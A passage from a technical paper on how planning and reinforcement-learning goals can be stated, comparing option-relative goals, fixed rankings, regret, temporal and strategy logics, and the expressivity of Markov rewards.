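Baral and Zhao's "try your best to reach p" is harder to explain, because its conditions apply again in every state the agent reaches. We can test a policy against this goal by grading what the policy does after each history. The grade is 3 if the policy guarantees p from there, 2 if it always keeps p reachable, 1 if it only makes p possible, and 0 if it rules p out. Once p has been true, the grade stays at 3. A policy meets the goal if, after every history it can produce, its grade is the highest any policy could achieve from that point.

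We could say that Y beats X if Y has the higher grade after some history that both can produce, but this relation does not always give a ranking, because two options can beat each other. In the five-state domain, π₂ does better than π₃ after s₁, s₂ but worse after s₁, s₃.

A narrower comparison avoids the conflict. Call Y an *improvement* on X if there is a history h such that:

- X and Y contain the same trajectories, apart from those that begin with h; and
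- Y has a higher grade than X after h.

On this definition, π₁ is an improvement on π₂, because they differ only after s₁, s₃, where π₁ does better. π₁ is also an improvement on π₃, because they differ only after s₁, s₂, where π₁ again does better. Neither π₂ nor π₃ is an improvement on the other, because they differ in both places and each does better in one.

Suppose an agent with memory is following a policy with outcome set X, and after h some other policy would get a higher grade. The agent could follow the first policy up to h and then switch to the other. This combined policy is on the menu, and its outcome set improves on X. So if X fails the goal, the menu contains an improvement on X. Conversely, if the menu contains an improvement on X, then a better grade was available after h, so X fails the goal. The goal therefore accepts exactly the outcome sets that nothing on the menu improves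 on. Whether Y improves on X depends only on the trajectories in the two sets, so the comparison is the same in every domain.

These comparisons cannot form a cycle. Switching to something better after h never lowers the grade at an earlier point on the way to h, because if p was certain, always reachable or possible at that point, it still is after the switch. If a series of improvements led back to the original outcome set, the grade at the shortest history where any switch took place would have risen at least once and never fallen, so it could not have returned to its original value.

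The comparison can also be made transitive by ranking Y above X whenever a series of improvements leads from X to Y. By the same reasoning, Y has a higher grade than X after the shortest history at which a switch took place. X therefore fails the goal on any menu that contains Y, so making the comparison transitive doesn't change which policies are acceptable.

The resulting ranking leaves some pairs of policies unranked. For example, suppose an agent can begin with action u or action v. Either may lead to a dead end. Otherwise, u leads to one state and v to another, and the agent's best action in each is a gamble on p. "u, then gamble" and "v, then gamble" are both acceptable. If the state after v gains an action that guarantees p, "v, then gamble" becomes unacceptable, but "u, then gamble" stays acceptable even though it can never reach the new action. On a single scale, two options tied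 for the top would remain tied whatever else became available.

The same argument covers "guarantee p if possible, otherwise keep p reachable" when it applies in every state, provided the goal again has a fixed pass mark. It also covers best effort, with *winning*, *pending* and *losing* as the grades. It does not automatically cover memoryless agents. A memoryless agent has to take the same action each time it visits a state, so if it passes through a state twice, it may be unable to follow one policy up to a certain point and then switch to another.

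### A goal that requires falling short

One of Baral and Zhao's goals is to meet the strong conditional goal while violating the strong cyclic one. Only π₂ satisfies this goal. In s₃ it takes a₄, which risks making p unreachable, although retrying a₃ would have kept p reachable.

If we delete a₃ from the domain, π₂ is still available and has the same outcome set, because it never used a₃. But no policy can now keep p reachable from s₃, so the strong cyclic goal requires nothing there, and π₂ meets it. The goal considered here requires violating the strong cyclic goal, so π₂ has become unacceptable in a smaller menu that still contains it. This violates contraction consistency. No fixed ranking of policies can explain the change, whether the acceptable policies are the top-ranked ones available or all those above a pass mark.

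In the smaller domain, no policy is acceptable under the goal. The agent could still fail to meet the strong cyclic standard only in s₂, where the strong goal requires a guarantee.

"Try your best" also refers to policies that the agent is not following, but only to reject the current policy if one of them does better. Removing alternatives therefore never makes an acceptable policy unacceptable. The goal that accepts only π₂ requires the agent to pass up a better alternative, so removing that alternative makes the goal impossible to satisfy.

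Few users would want a robot to gamble for the sake of gambling, but some human goals do depend on the available options. A hunger strike is a protest only if there is food to refuse. If the prison runs out of food, the prisoner eats just as little, but not eating is no longer a protest.

More useful goals also fail the test. One is A_pol□E◇p, the goal of the guard robot that waits outside a room. If the robot loses the only action that opens the door, waiting becomes unacceptable, although the robot never used that action. The goal of travelling to B with a guaranteed way to recharge also fails. If the robot loses its only reliable means of reaching a charger, its route becomes unacceptable, even if it never needed to recharge.

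By contrast, E◇p → E_pol◇p, which requires the agent to keep p possible if p is possible, passes the test when it applies at the start. A policy that keeps p possible remains acceptable whatever other options are removed. A policy that was acceptable only because p was impossible also remains acceptable, since removing options cannot make p possible.

### Manners and information

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. In his best-known example, a dinner guest who could take the last apple in the basket politely takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, the guest would have taken one. Let x be taking nothing, y taking the first apple and z taking the second. The guest chooses x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z}, so y is acceptable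 from the larger menu but not from the smaller one. Both choices make sense for someone who likes apples and has good manners.

A second example of Sen's, which Bossert and Suzumura also discuss, works differently because the menu provides information. Someone invited to tea by a distant acquaintance prefers going to staying at home, but stays at home if the acquaintance also offers cocaine. The person learns from the extra option what kind of household it is. An agent that already knows its domain completely cannot learn from the menu in this way, but one that is still learning about its surroundings could.

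### Regret

Minimizing regret makes choices depend on the menu even when manners and new information are not involved. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) defines an option's regret under given conditions as the best score any option on the menu would have earned under those conditions, minus the option's own score. The *minimax regret* rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest.

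Consider a courier robot that does not know whether the lift is working. It can choose from three routes.

| Route | Score if the lift works | Score if it is broken | Largest regret, menu {A, B} | Largest regret, menu {A, B, C} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 10 | – | 8 |

With only A and B available, A's largest regret is 5 − 2 = 3 and B's is 8 − 4 = 4, so the robot takes A. Adding C raises the best possible score with a broken lift from 5 to 10. A's largest regret rises to 8 and B's only to 5, so the robot switches to B, even though it never takes C. Route B is acceptable from the larger menu but not from the smaller one, which violates contraction consistency.

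Halpern and Leung distinguish the menu of options that the agent can still choose from the menu that it uses to calculate regret. If the second menu stays fixed, minimax regret satisfies contraction consistency. For example, a robot that always measures regret against A, B and C takes B even when C is unavailable.

The distinction matters most when an agent makes several decisions in a row. Halpern and Leung give the example of a student who has an exam in two days and does not know whether it will be easy or hard. The scores below are illustrative and satisfy the conditions they impose.

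| Plan | Easy exam | Hard exam | Largest regret on day one | Largest regret on day two, first plan dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 0 | 6 | 5 | – |
| Play, then study | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Play both days | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

On the first day, the student decides to play and then study. By the second day, studying on both days is no longer possible. If the student drops that plan from the comparison, playing again has the smaller regret, so the student puts off studying once more. If the student keeps it in the comparison, the regrets are still 3 and 4, and the student studies as intended.

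Halpern and Leung prove that such reversals never occur if the comparison always includes the forgone plans and the student learns nothing new in the meantime. Reversals can still occur if the student does learn something new. In another version of the example, the student learns after the first day whether the exam will be hard, and then prefers to play in either case.

P-CTL\* does not give users this choice. EP covers only the policies that the agent could follow from its current state, so it leaves out opportunities the agent has already lost. This is not a problem for "try your best", because that goal never counts the loss of alternatives against a policy. A user who wanted a robot to minimise regret would have to say whether its lost opportunities still count.

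### Redescribing the options

Defenders of fixed rankings usually answer Sen's dinner guest example by describing the options more fully. With one apple in the basket, the guest can "take the last apple" or "take nothing". With two, the guest can "take an apple and leave one for somebody else" or "take nothing". A fixed ranking then puts taking an apple and leaving one first, taking nothing second and taking the last apple third. Since "take the last apple" is not an option when there are two apples, the guest does not violate contraction consistency.

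In planning, this reply often needs no extra work. If the states record how many apples are in the basket, the trajectory on which a robot takes the only apple differs from the one on which it takes one of two, and a fixed ranking can treat them differently. The reply is harder to apply to the goal that accepts only π₂ and to the guard's goal, because in both cases the states stay the same and only the agent's possible actions change. Only a fluent for the agent's abilities, such as "the robot can open this door", would distinguish the outcome sets.

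This reply fits every possible pattern of choices, so it cannot show that anyone's goal is a ranking. Suppose each option's description includes the whole menu from which the agent chose it. "X from M" and "X from N" are then different options whenever M and N differ, so no option ever appears on two menus. Contraction consistency cannot fail, because it constrains only options that appear on more than one menu. For any pattern of choices, including that of the diner who switched to brownies, we can rank "X from M" above "Y from M" whenever X is acceptable from M and Y is not.

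Bossert and Suzumura propose a compromise that keeps the original options. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each with a menu and an option that the norm forbids on that menu. The agent then uses a fixed ranking to choose the best remaining option. For the dinner guest, the only pair forbids taking the apple when the menu is {x, y}. The guest's liking for apples is therefore stable, while the rule of politeness depends on the menu.

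But the list can be as long as the theorist likes. If it forbids every option the agent did not choose, a ranking that ties all the options explains any behaviour. Bossert and Suzumura allow any list of norms in their formal results, though they don't claim that every such list is desirable. We can learn about the agent from their method only if there is independent evidence for the norm.

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler's *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* uses several rankings instead of one. The dinner guest needs two rankings, one that puts an apple first when there are two apples and another that puts taking nothing first when there is only one. This approach has a similar weakness, because if the agent always chooses exactly one option, a separate ranking for each option, with that option at the top, can explain any pattern of choices. Using several rankings is informative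 only when a few of them explain choices from many menus.

### What would settle the matter for a given goal

Redescription is reasonable when the user cares about the added feature and could have named it without seeing the agent's options. One can test this by varying the feature and the options separately.

In the apple example, the basket could hold a second apple that the other guests can reach but the robot cannot. The robot's menu would still be "take the one apple within reach" or "take nothing". If the user now thinks it polite to take the apple, politeness depends on whether one is left for others, which is a fact about the state that a fixed ranking can include. If the user still objects, the rule is about the robot's own choice.

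The same method works for the guard. Suppose the robot can no longer open the door, but a colleague stationed beside it can. If the user is satisfied, the goal was that somebody could enter in an emergency, and a fluent for this is enough. If the user insists that the robot itself must be able to enter, even though it never does, the goal depends on the robot's options, and adding a fluent for its abilities only moves that dependence into the description of the states.

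| Goal | Can losing an unused option make an acceptable policy unacceptable? | What a fixed ranking would need |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee p, otherwise keep it reachable (at the start) | no | grades and a pass mark |
| Try your best (in every state, with memory) | no | the comparison by improvements |
| The goal that accepts only π₂ | yes | whether the agent passed up a safer policy |
| Wait where entry is possible | yes | whether the robot could enter |
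| Do not take the last apple | yes, if options are just "apple" and "nothing" | how many apples are left |
| Minimise the largest regret | yes | the best score that was available under each condition |

For the first two goals, further judgments about which policies are acceptable cannot settle which view is right, because a mapping from menus to acceptable outcome sets and a fixed ranking make the same policies acceptable in every domain. A user who only wants the robot to behave well can use either.

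Comparisons between domains can still distinguish the mapping from the ranking. Suppose the caretaker has gone home, and the robot kicks the door because it has no better option. Under the mapping, this fully meets the robot's goal, just as ringing the bell does when the caretaker is on duty, and neither result is better than the other. The ranking puts a guarantee above a gamble even when they occur in different domains. A user who would pay to have the caretaker back, only so that the robot is sure to get in, has a preference that only the ranking captures.

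## Can logics and reward functions state option-relative goals?

A designer who wants a robot to do its best needs a way to state that goal. Baral and Zhao argued that "one needs to quantify over policies" to state that the agent can guarantee p. They proved that π-CTL\* cannot state this, but their proof does not show that quantifying over policies is necessary. Formulas of π-CTL\* describe states and paths but cannot refer to actions, which is enough to explain the failure.

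### Guarantees without policy quantifiers

If a formula may refer to actions, it can describe the states from which the agent can guarantee p:

μX.(p ∨ some action is executable and all its outcomes lie in X).

The symbol μ stands for the smallest set X that fits the description. Dos Santos and colleagues' planner builds this set in rounds, searching backwards from the states where p is true. Such formulas belong to the *modal μ-calculus*, in which ⟨a⟩true means "a is executable" and [a]X means "every outcome of a lies in X".

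In Baral and Zhao's two domains, where only the first has the reliable action a₁, the rounds go as follows.

| Round | Set in the first domain | Set in the second domain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s₂ | s₂ |
| 2 | s₁, s₂ | s₂ |
| 3 | no change | no change |

In the first domain, a₁ always takes the agent from s₁ to s₂, so the second round adds s₁ to the set. In the second domain, a₂ may leave the agent in s₁, so s₁ never enters the set. The formula is therefore true at s₁ only in the first domain, although it does not mention policies.

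The formula distinguishes the two domains because it quantifies over the outcomes of each action separately. A fixpoint formula that could refer only to "some next state" and "every next state" would have the same truth value in both domains, because a₁ adds no new sequence of states.

A nested formula describes the states from which some policy always keeps p reachable:

νX.μY.(p ∨ some action has an outcome in Y and all its outcomes in X).

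Here ν stands for the largest set X that the formula maps to itself. In the five-state domain, the calculation starts with all five states in X. The inner part of the formula finds every state from which p is reachable, which removes the dead end s₅. On the next pass, a₁ no longer qualifies because it may lead to s₅, so s₁ is removed too. State s₃ stays because a₃ leads only to s₃ or s₄. The result is s₂, s₃ and s₄, the states where a strong cyclic policy exists (or p is already true).

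These two formulas can replace the EP conditions in the strong and strong cyclic parts of "try your best", and E◇p can replace the EP condition in the weak part. The goal can then be stated without EP, though it still needs A_pol and E_pol to describe the policy under test.

The ordinary μ-calculus has no expression for "some action", so the formula has to list the actions by name, and someone has to extend the list whenever the agent gains a new action. Pereira's α-CTL doesn't need such a list.

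### What policy quantifiers add

EP can express more than these formulas when the agent has no memory. In the four-state example, a memoryless agent could not visit p and then q because it needed two different moves in s₁. We can add a copy of s₁, called s₁′, with the same moves and the same values of p and q, and have the agent return to s₁′ instead of s₁ after it visits p. A memoryless agent can then succeed by going to p from s₁ and to q from s₁′.

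The formula EP A_pol◇(p ∧ ◇q) is therefore false at s₁ in the original domain and true at s₁ in the new one. But any μ-calculus formula built from p, q and the names of actions has the same truth value at s₁ in both domains, because every move in one has a matching move in the other, leading to states that again match.

EP adds something because it covers exactly the policies the agent can follow. For an agent with memory and any LTL condition, the μ-calculus can state that some policy guarantees the condition, though the formula may be far longer than the condition itself.

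### The environment as a second player

Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman had already introduced quantifiers over strategies in *alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL), which describes games. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩◇p is true if the players in group C have strategies that together ensure ◇p, whatever the other players do. ATL\* extends ATL to allow any LTL condition in place of ◇p.

A domain becomes a game if we treat the environment as a second player. At each step, the agent chooses an action and the environment chooses a number that determines the outcome. The game at s₁ in the first domain looks like this.

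| Agent's action | Next state if the environment chooses 1 | Next state if it chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| nop | s₁ | s₁ |
| a₁ | s₂ | s₂ |
| a₂ | s₁ | s₂ |

The formula ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩◇p is true here because a₁ leads to s₂ whichever move the environment makes. If a₁ is removed, the formula is false, because the environment can always respond to a₂ with 1. The formula therefore has the same meaning as EP A_pol◇p.

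Baral and Zhao knew of ATL in 2006 but doubted that it corresponds simply to their own language. They gave three reasons:

- ATL deals with games in which each transition is deterministic, while their domains have one agent and non-deterministic transitions.
- A game must give every player a move in every state.
- Their language allows formulas such as E◇p, which they thought a game could no longer express.

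The answers to the first two are in the table. Once both players have chosen, the next state is fixed. Both players always have a move, because the agent has nop and the environment can choose a number even when the choice makes no difference.

The third is mistaken. If the agent and the environment form one group, each of their joint strategies produces a single path, and they can produce any path in the domain. So ⟨⟨agent, environment⟩⟩◇p is true exactly when E◇p is. In the table, the agent and the environment reach p by choosing a₂ and 2. A group with no members can ensure only what happens on every path, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ means the same as A.

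Zhao later raised a better objection, that E f and EP E_pol f differ because some paths do not follow any policy. This is true for memoryless agents. In the original four-state domain, a path visits p and then q, so E◇(p ∧ ◇q) is true, but no memoryless policy can produce that path. Strategies in standard ATL may depend on the history, so every path follows some strategy and the difference disappears. A version of ATL with memoryless strategies would restore the difference, but its joint strategies would no longer produce every path, so a full translation needs both kinds of strategy.

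ATL also has no counterpart of A_pol, so it cannot refer to the policy under test. Its formulas describe a state, so they would accept every policy or none if used as goals, as EP A_pol◇inside does.

ATL\* gets round this for the strong goal. Consider the condition

□(⟨⟨agent⟩⟩◇p → ◇p),

which is true on a trajectory if p comes about whenever the agent could have guaranteed it. A policy meets Baral and Zhao's strong conditional goal exactly when all its trajectories satisfy this condition. The goal can therefore use the subset rule, with a set T that changes from one domain to another. The weak and strong cyclic goals cannot do the same, because they require a policy to make some trajectories possible, and the subset rule gives no credit for that.

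### Logics that name strategies

ATL also does not hold the agent's strategy fixed when one quantifier appears inside another. For example, the formula ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩□⟨⟨agent, environment⟩⟩◇p does not express that a strong cyclic policy exists, because the inner quantifier lets the agent switch to a different strategy. If the agent's only useful action might lead to either p or a dead end, no strong cyclic policy exists. The agent can still satisfy the formula by standing still, because p stays reachable by another strategy.

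*Strategy Logic* solves this by using variables for strategies. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Henzinger and Nir Piterman introduced it for two players, and Fabio Mogavero, Aniello Murano and Moshe Vardi extended it to any number. A formula can say which player follows which strategy, and can change one player's strategy while keeping the other's. The existence of a strong cyclic policy becomes:

- there is an agent strategy x such that, for every environment strategy y,
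- at every point when x is played against y, there is an environment strategy z such that x leads to p from there if the environment switches to z.

The agent keeps x throughout, so standing still no longer counts.

Naming strategies also makes it possible to compare two of them under the same conditions. Write x ✓ y if agent strategy x achieves the goal against environment strategy y. Then x′ dominates x if

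∀y (x ✓ y → x′ ✓ y) ∧ ∃y (x′ ✓ y ∧ ¬(x ✓ y)).

Best effort means that no such x′ exists. Checking this requires comparing the two agent strategies against the same environment behaviour y. P-CTL\* cannot do this directly, because EP replaces the policy under test and the logic has no variables for the environment's behaviour. This limitation matters little for a single target p, since the weak and strong conditional goals together capture best effort for memoryless policies. The Strategy Logic comparison works for any LTL condition without a separate list of grades.

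### What the extra power costs

Zhao shows that, for π-CTL\*, checking a policy is PSPACE-complete and finding one in a compactly described domain is EXPTIME-hard. The EXPTIME-hardness result extends to P-CTL\*, because every π-CTL\* formula is also a P-CTL\* formula. Zhao gives no upper bound for P-CTL\*.

If an agent is memoryless and the input lists the domain state by state, a policy is a short table with one action per state. To evaluate EP f, a program can go through the tables one at a time, evaluating f for each and reusing the same memory. This may take a long time, but it needs only polynomial memory. Checking a P-CTL\* goal is therefore PSPACE-complete too, and so is finding a policy that meets it. In a compact description, n fluents can stand for 2ⁿ states, so the same method may need exponential memory.

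The next table compares the cost of evaluating a formula when the input lists every state.

| Language | Cost |
|---|---|
| ATL | polynomial time |
| CTL\*, π-CTL\*, and P-CTL\* with memoryless policies | PSPACE-complete |
| ATL\* | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Strategy Logic | grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials |

Allowing policies to use memory makes P-CTL\* computationally harder, because its formulas can then express that some history-dependent policy guarantees an arbitrary LTL condition. Deciding whether such a policy exists is already 2EXPTIME-complete.

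The entry for Strategy Logic, a result of Mogavero and colleagues, shows how running time grows with the length of the formula. For a fixed formula, the time grows only polynomially with the size of the domain. Still, a designer who wants a best-effort strategy is better off with a dedicated algorithm, which needs only doubly exponential time, than with a general program for Strategy Logic.

### One reward for two domains

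In reinforcement learning, a designer usually specifies a task with numbers instead of a formula. An ordinary reward function, also called a *Markov* reward function, assigns each step a number that may depend on the current state, the action and the next state. The agent tries to maximise the expected total reward, where a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

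Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 when it reaches p and nothing otherwise, with γ = 0.9, and a₂ succeeds half the time. In the first of the two domains, a₁ is worth 1. The value V of repeating a₂ satisfies

V = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V,

so V is about 0.91. Doing nothing is worth 0. The agent therefore chooses a₁ when it is available and otherwise repeats a₂, as Baral and Zhao's goal requires. The reward function is the same in both domains.

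The same reward can also select the right policy in the five-state domain. Suppose a₁ leads to s₂, s₃ and s₅ with equal probability, and each of the other uncertain actions reaches p half the time. The middle column below gives the value of each policy. The last column shows what happens if a₃, which the agent can safely retry in s₃, succeeds only one time in twenty.

| Policy | Value if a₃ succeeds half the time | Value if a₃ succeeds 5% of the time |
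|---|---|---|
| π₁ | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| π₂ | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| π₃ | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| π₄ | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| π₅ | 0 | 0 |

With the first set of probabilities, the agent follows π₁, the only policy that meets Baral and Zhao's goal. With the second, it follows π₂ and takes the risky action a₄ in s₃. Each action has the same possible outcomes in both cases, so π₁ is still the only policy that meets the goal.

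Discounting favours faster routes, not more certain ones, and the more certain route only happened to be favoured in the first domain. Suppose an agent can either take a sure route of ten steps or try a single action that reaches p half the time and otherwise leads to a dead end. The gamble is worth 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the sure route is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, so the agent gambles. Raising γ to 0.95 makes the sure route worth about 0.63, but a sure route of fifteen steps is then worth only about 0.49. For every γ below 1, a long enough sure route is worth less than the gamble.

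Without discounting, a policy's value is its probability of reaching p. The sure route then ranks above the gamble, but a₁ and a₂ tie, because an agent that keeps repeating a₂ reaches p with probability one. A small penalty for each action breaks the tie, but the gamble then ranks above the sure route again. With a penalty of 0.01 per action and none for nop, a₁ is worth 0.99 and a₂ is worth 0.98, but the ten-step sure route is worth 0.90 and a gamble that succeeds 95 per cent of the time is worth 0.94.

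### Why no discounted reward works in every domain

For γ below 1, no single reward function, however complicated, makes exactly the guaranteeing policies optimal in every domain where a guarantee exists. The argument uses two states, s and m, where p is false. Let W(s) and W(m) be the returns for going straight to p from s and from m by the same action. A second action moves between s and m, with reward r(s,m) for going from s to m and r(m,s) for going from m to s.

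1. Compare the direct route from s with the detour through m. In one domain the direct route is certain and the last step of the detour has a tiny chance of failure, so the direct route must be worth more. In another domain the tiny chance of failure is on the direct route, so the detour must be worth more. Both must remain true however small the chance is, so the two routes have equal returns when they succeed: W(s) = r(s,m) + γW(m).
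2. The same comparison from m gives W(m) = r(m,s) + γW(s).
3. Now suppose an agent moves back and forth between s and m forever. Its return C satisfies C = r(s,m) + γr(m,s) + γ²C. Substituting from the first two steps gives C = W(s).

Wandering forever therefore has the same value as going straight to p. In a domain that allows both, the reward function cannot make guaranteeing p strictly better than wandering. So although "guarantee p if you can" corresponds to a fixed ranking, no discounted reward function produces that ranking in every domain.

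### Tasks that rewards cannot express in one domain

Even in a single domain, Markov reward functions cannot express every set of acceptable policies. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, considered three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of trajectories of fixed length. For each, they found a task in some environment that no Markov reward function can express.

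Their main example has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. If both ways of doing this are optimal, then each action is optimal in each state. Using the same action in both states must then also be optimal, although the task forbids it, so no Markov reward can express this task. Nor can any Markov reward express "always move in the same direction" on a grid.

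The courier robot that must deliver to one predictable place has the same problem. Suppose it enters by the east door or the west door, each with probability one half, and then takes the parcel to the desk or the mail room. One acceptable policy always uses the desk, and the other always uses the mail room. The two unacceptable policies use the desk from one door and the mail room from the other. Together, the acceptable policies produce the same four runs as the unacceptable ones, with the same probabilities. The two pairs of policies therefore have the same total value, so the acceptable policies cannot both be better than both unacceptable ones.

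This argument applies to any score that depends on the run, so letting the reward depend on the history does not help. The goal is absolute because the same outcome sets are acceptable in every building. Rewards fail here for the same reason that sets of trajectories did.

Several rewards together can express goals that a single reward cannot. Suppose one reward gives the robot 1 for going from the east door to the desk or from the west door to the mail room, and a second reward gives it 1 for the other two combinations. Both acceptable policies have an expected value of one half on each reward, while each unacceptable policy has 1 on one reward and 0 on the other. Requiring at least one half on both rewards therefore accepts exactly the right policies. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that every set of deterministic policies has a set of rewards that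 characterises it in this way.

Abel and colleagues give a second kind of counterexample, a preference between two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. It is less worrying because the two policies behave identically. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) derives preferences over policies from preferences over the outcomes they produce, so such a preference cannot arise under its approach.

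Abel and colleagues proved that some environments have inexpressible tasks. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) wrongly extends this result to every finite environment. An environment with a single state is a counterexample, because a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest expresses any set of acceptable policies.

Inexpressible tasks are nevertheless common. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of a small environment, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible, and rewards could express a smaller share of the sets as the acceptable policies became less alike.

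They also give a method for finding a suitable reward if one exists. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, where each weight is how often the policy takes a given action in a given state, with later visits counting for less. Requiring one policy to be better than another therefore gives a linear inequality, and linear programming can solve all the inequalities together in polynomial time. For a set of acceptable policies, the method only needs to compare them with the policies that differ from one of them in a single state. If the rewards may take only a fixed, finite set of values, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard.

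The designer can extend the method to several environments by combining their inequalities. But Abel and colleagues show that a task can be expressible in each of two environments even if no single reward works in both. In their example, the agent must take a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂. In one environment, a₁ keeps the agent in its current state and a₂ moves it to the other state. In the other environment, these effects are reversed. An agent following the right policy ends up in s₁ in the first environment and in s₂ in the second, so a reward that depends only on the state cannot favour that policy in both.

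The proof by Abel and colleagues covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. A reward of 1 for taking a₁ in s₁ or a₂ in s₂, which depends on the action too, works in both environments. They suspect that similar examples exist for rewards that depend on actions, but they do not give one.

### Rewards that depend on what is possible

Option-relative goals are harder to state, because the set of acceptable policies changes with the domain. The modal rewards in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, which depend on the transition function, cover such goals. The paper proves that no ordinary reward matches a modal reward in every environment, unless the modal reward is *vacuous*. But it defines a modal reward as vacuous if one ordinary reward orders policies the same way in every environment. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether a particular task's modal reward is vacuous, and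 each task needs its own argument.

Suppose the guard robot, which must wait where it could enter, chooses between an east post and a west post at the start of the night and can't leave afterwards. In one building only the east door opens, and in another only the west door does. Waiting at a given post produces the same run in both buildings, so any ordinary reward ranks the two posts the same way in both. But the user prefers the east post in the first building and the west post in the second.

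A designer who knows the building can write a reward that favours the right post. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* argues that this requires working out by hand which states satisfy the condition, when the purpose of reinforcement learning is to let an agent cope with environments that nobody has modelled. It also gives a practical reason to want modal tasks. An agent trained in a simulation may be safer if it avoids states from which it could quickly reach danger, as well as the danger itself, because the simulation may underestimate the risk.

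The same paper proves two related limits on ordinary rewards:

- If a user has several reward functions and a rule for combining them into one ordering of policies, a single reward can produce that ordering only if it is a weighted sum of the originals. Except in degenerate cases, this excludes strict priorities, such as "reach p as reliably as possible, and only then save fuel".
- If two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, and γ is at least 0.5, then the return under one is the return under the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. A designer therefore cannot make an agent more cautious while keeping its ranking of trajectories. Freire and Delgado's constant K can do this, but it is not a Markov reward.

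The second limit can disappear if we consider only the trajectories possible in one environment. In a tree-shaped environment, for instance, a designer can transform the returns freely. But the resulting reward depends on that environment and may not produce the same behaviour in another.

All these results require the reward to order all policies correctly. If the designer only needs a given deterministic policy to be optimal in one known environment, a Markov reward always exists, such as one that gives 0 for each action the policy takes and −1 for every other action. The paper still requires the full ordering because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in complex environments, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies sensibly.

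An appendix sketches a way to learn modal tasks. Alongside its main task, the agent learns the best value it could achieve from each state on one or more side tasks, called *affordances*. The main reward may depend on these values. For "always be able to return to the start", the side task is to return, and the agent gets almost no reward for entering a state from which the value of returning is close to zero. The agent has to learn the side tasks "off-policy", which means learning what it could achieve if it acted differently. The value of a side task thus serves a purpose similar to that of EP. The paper does not implement or test the method.

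It suits the guard better than it suits "guarantee p if you can". The definition requires the main reward to change continuously with the values of the side tasks, so the requirement cannot change completely when a value drops just below certainty. Side tasks also use a discount factor below 1, so with γ = 0.9 a state that offers only the one-step gamble would again get a higher value than a state with a sure ten-step route.

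### Comparisons within each environment

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to Markov rewards. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares the policy orderings that 17 ways of specifying an objective can express. None of the 17 is clearly best. For example, LTL, long-run average reward and *reward machines* can each express a task that the other two cannot. A reward machine is a finite automaton that tracks the agent's progress and determines the current reward. The most expressive methods, such as listing the ordering of policies directly, are probably too hard to optimise in general.

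LTL and rewards each have advantages. One advantage of rewards is that they can rank outcomes more finely. Suppose an agent chooses between three routes, each with only one possible result. An LTL formula is either true or false on each route, so it can sort them into at most two grades, while rewards of 0, 1 and 2 put all three in order.

The original four-state domain, where the agent should visit p and then q, provides an example for the other direction. Suppose a memoryless agent in s₁ goes towards p with probability x and towards q otherwise, and cannot leave the state where q holds. If x is less than 1, the agent succeeds exactly when its first choice is p, so its probability of success is x. If x equals 1, it never goes to q and always fails. The probability of success therefore rises with x as x approaches 1, but drops to 0 at x = 1. No discounted reward or discounted reward machine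 can order the policies by probability of success, because a tiny change in a policy can change its discounted value only slightly.

Subramani and colleagues count one method as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce all the orderings that the other can, so a designer may choose a new specification for each environment. By this standard, modal rewards are no more expressive than ordinary ones, because for any modal reward and any environment, some ordinary reward produces the same ordering. The comparison therefore cannot show which methods can state an option-relative goal in a single specification that works across environments.

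More recent work has mainly extended what rewards can track about the agent's history. Because a reward machine has finitely many states, it cannot check conditions that require unlimited counting, such as whether a robot has delivered as many parcels as it collected. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) replaces the automaton with a more powerful monitor, which can count and handle conditions with parameters, and lets the agent see the monitor's state. Rewards can then express more goals about what the agent has done, but they still cannot express the guard's goal, because the guard's history at each post is the same whether or not the door beside that post opens.
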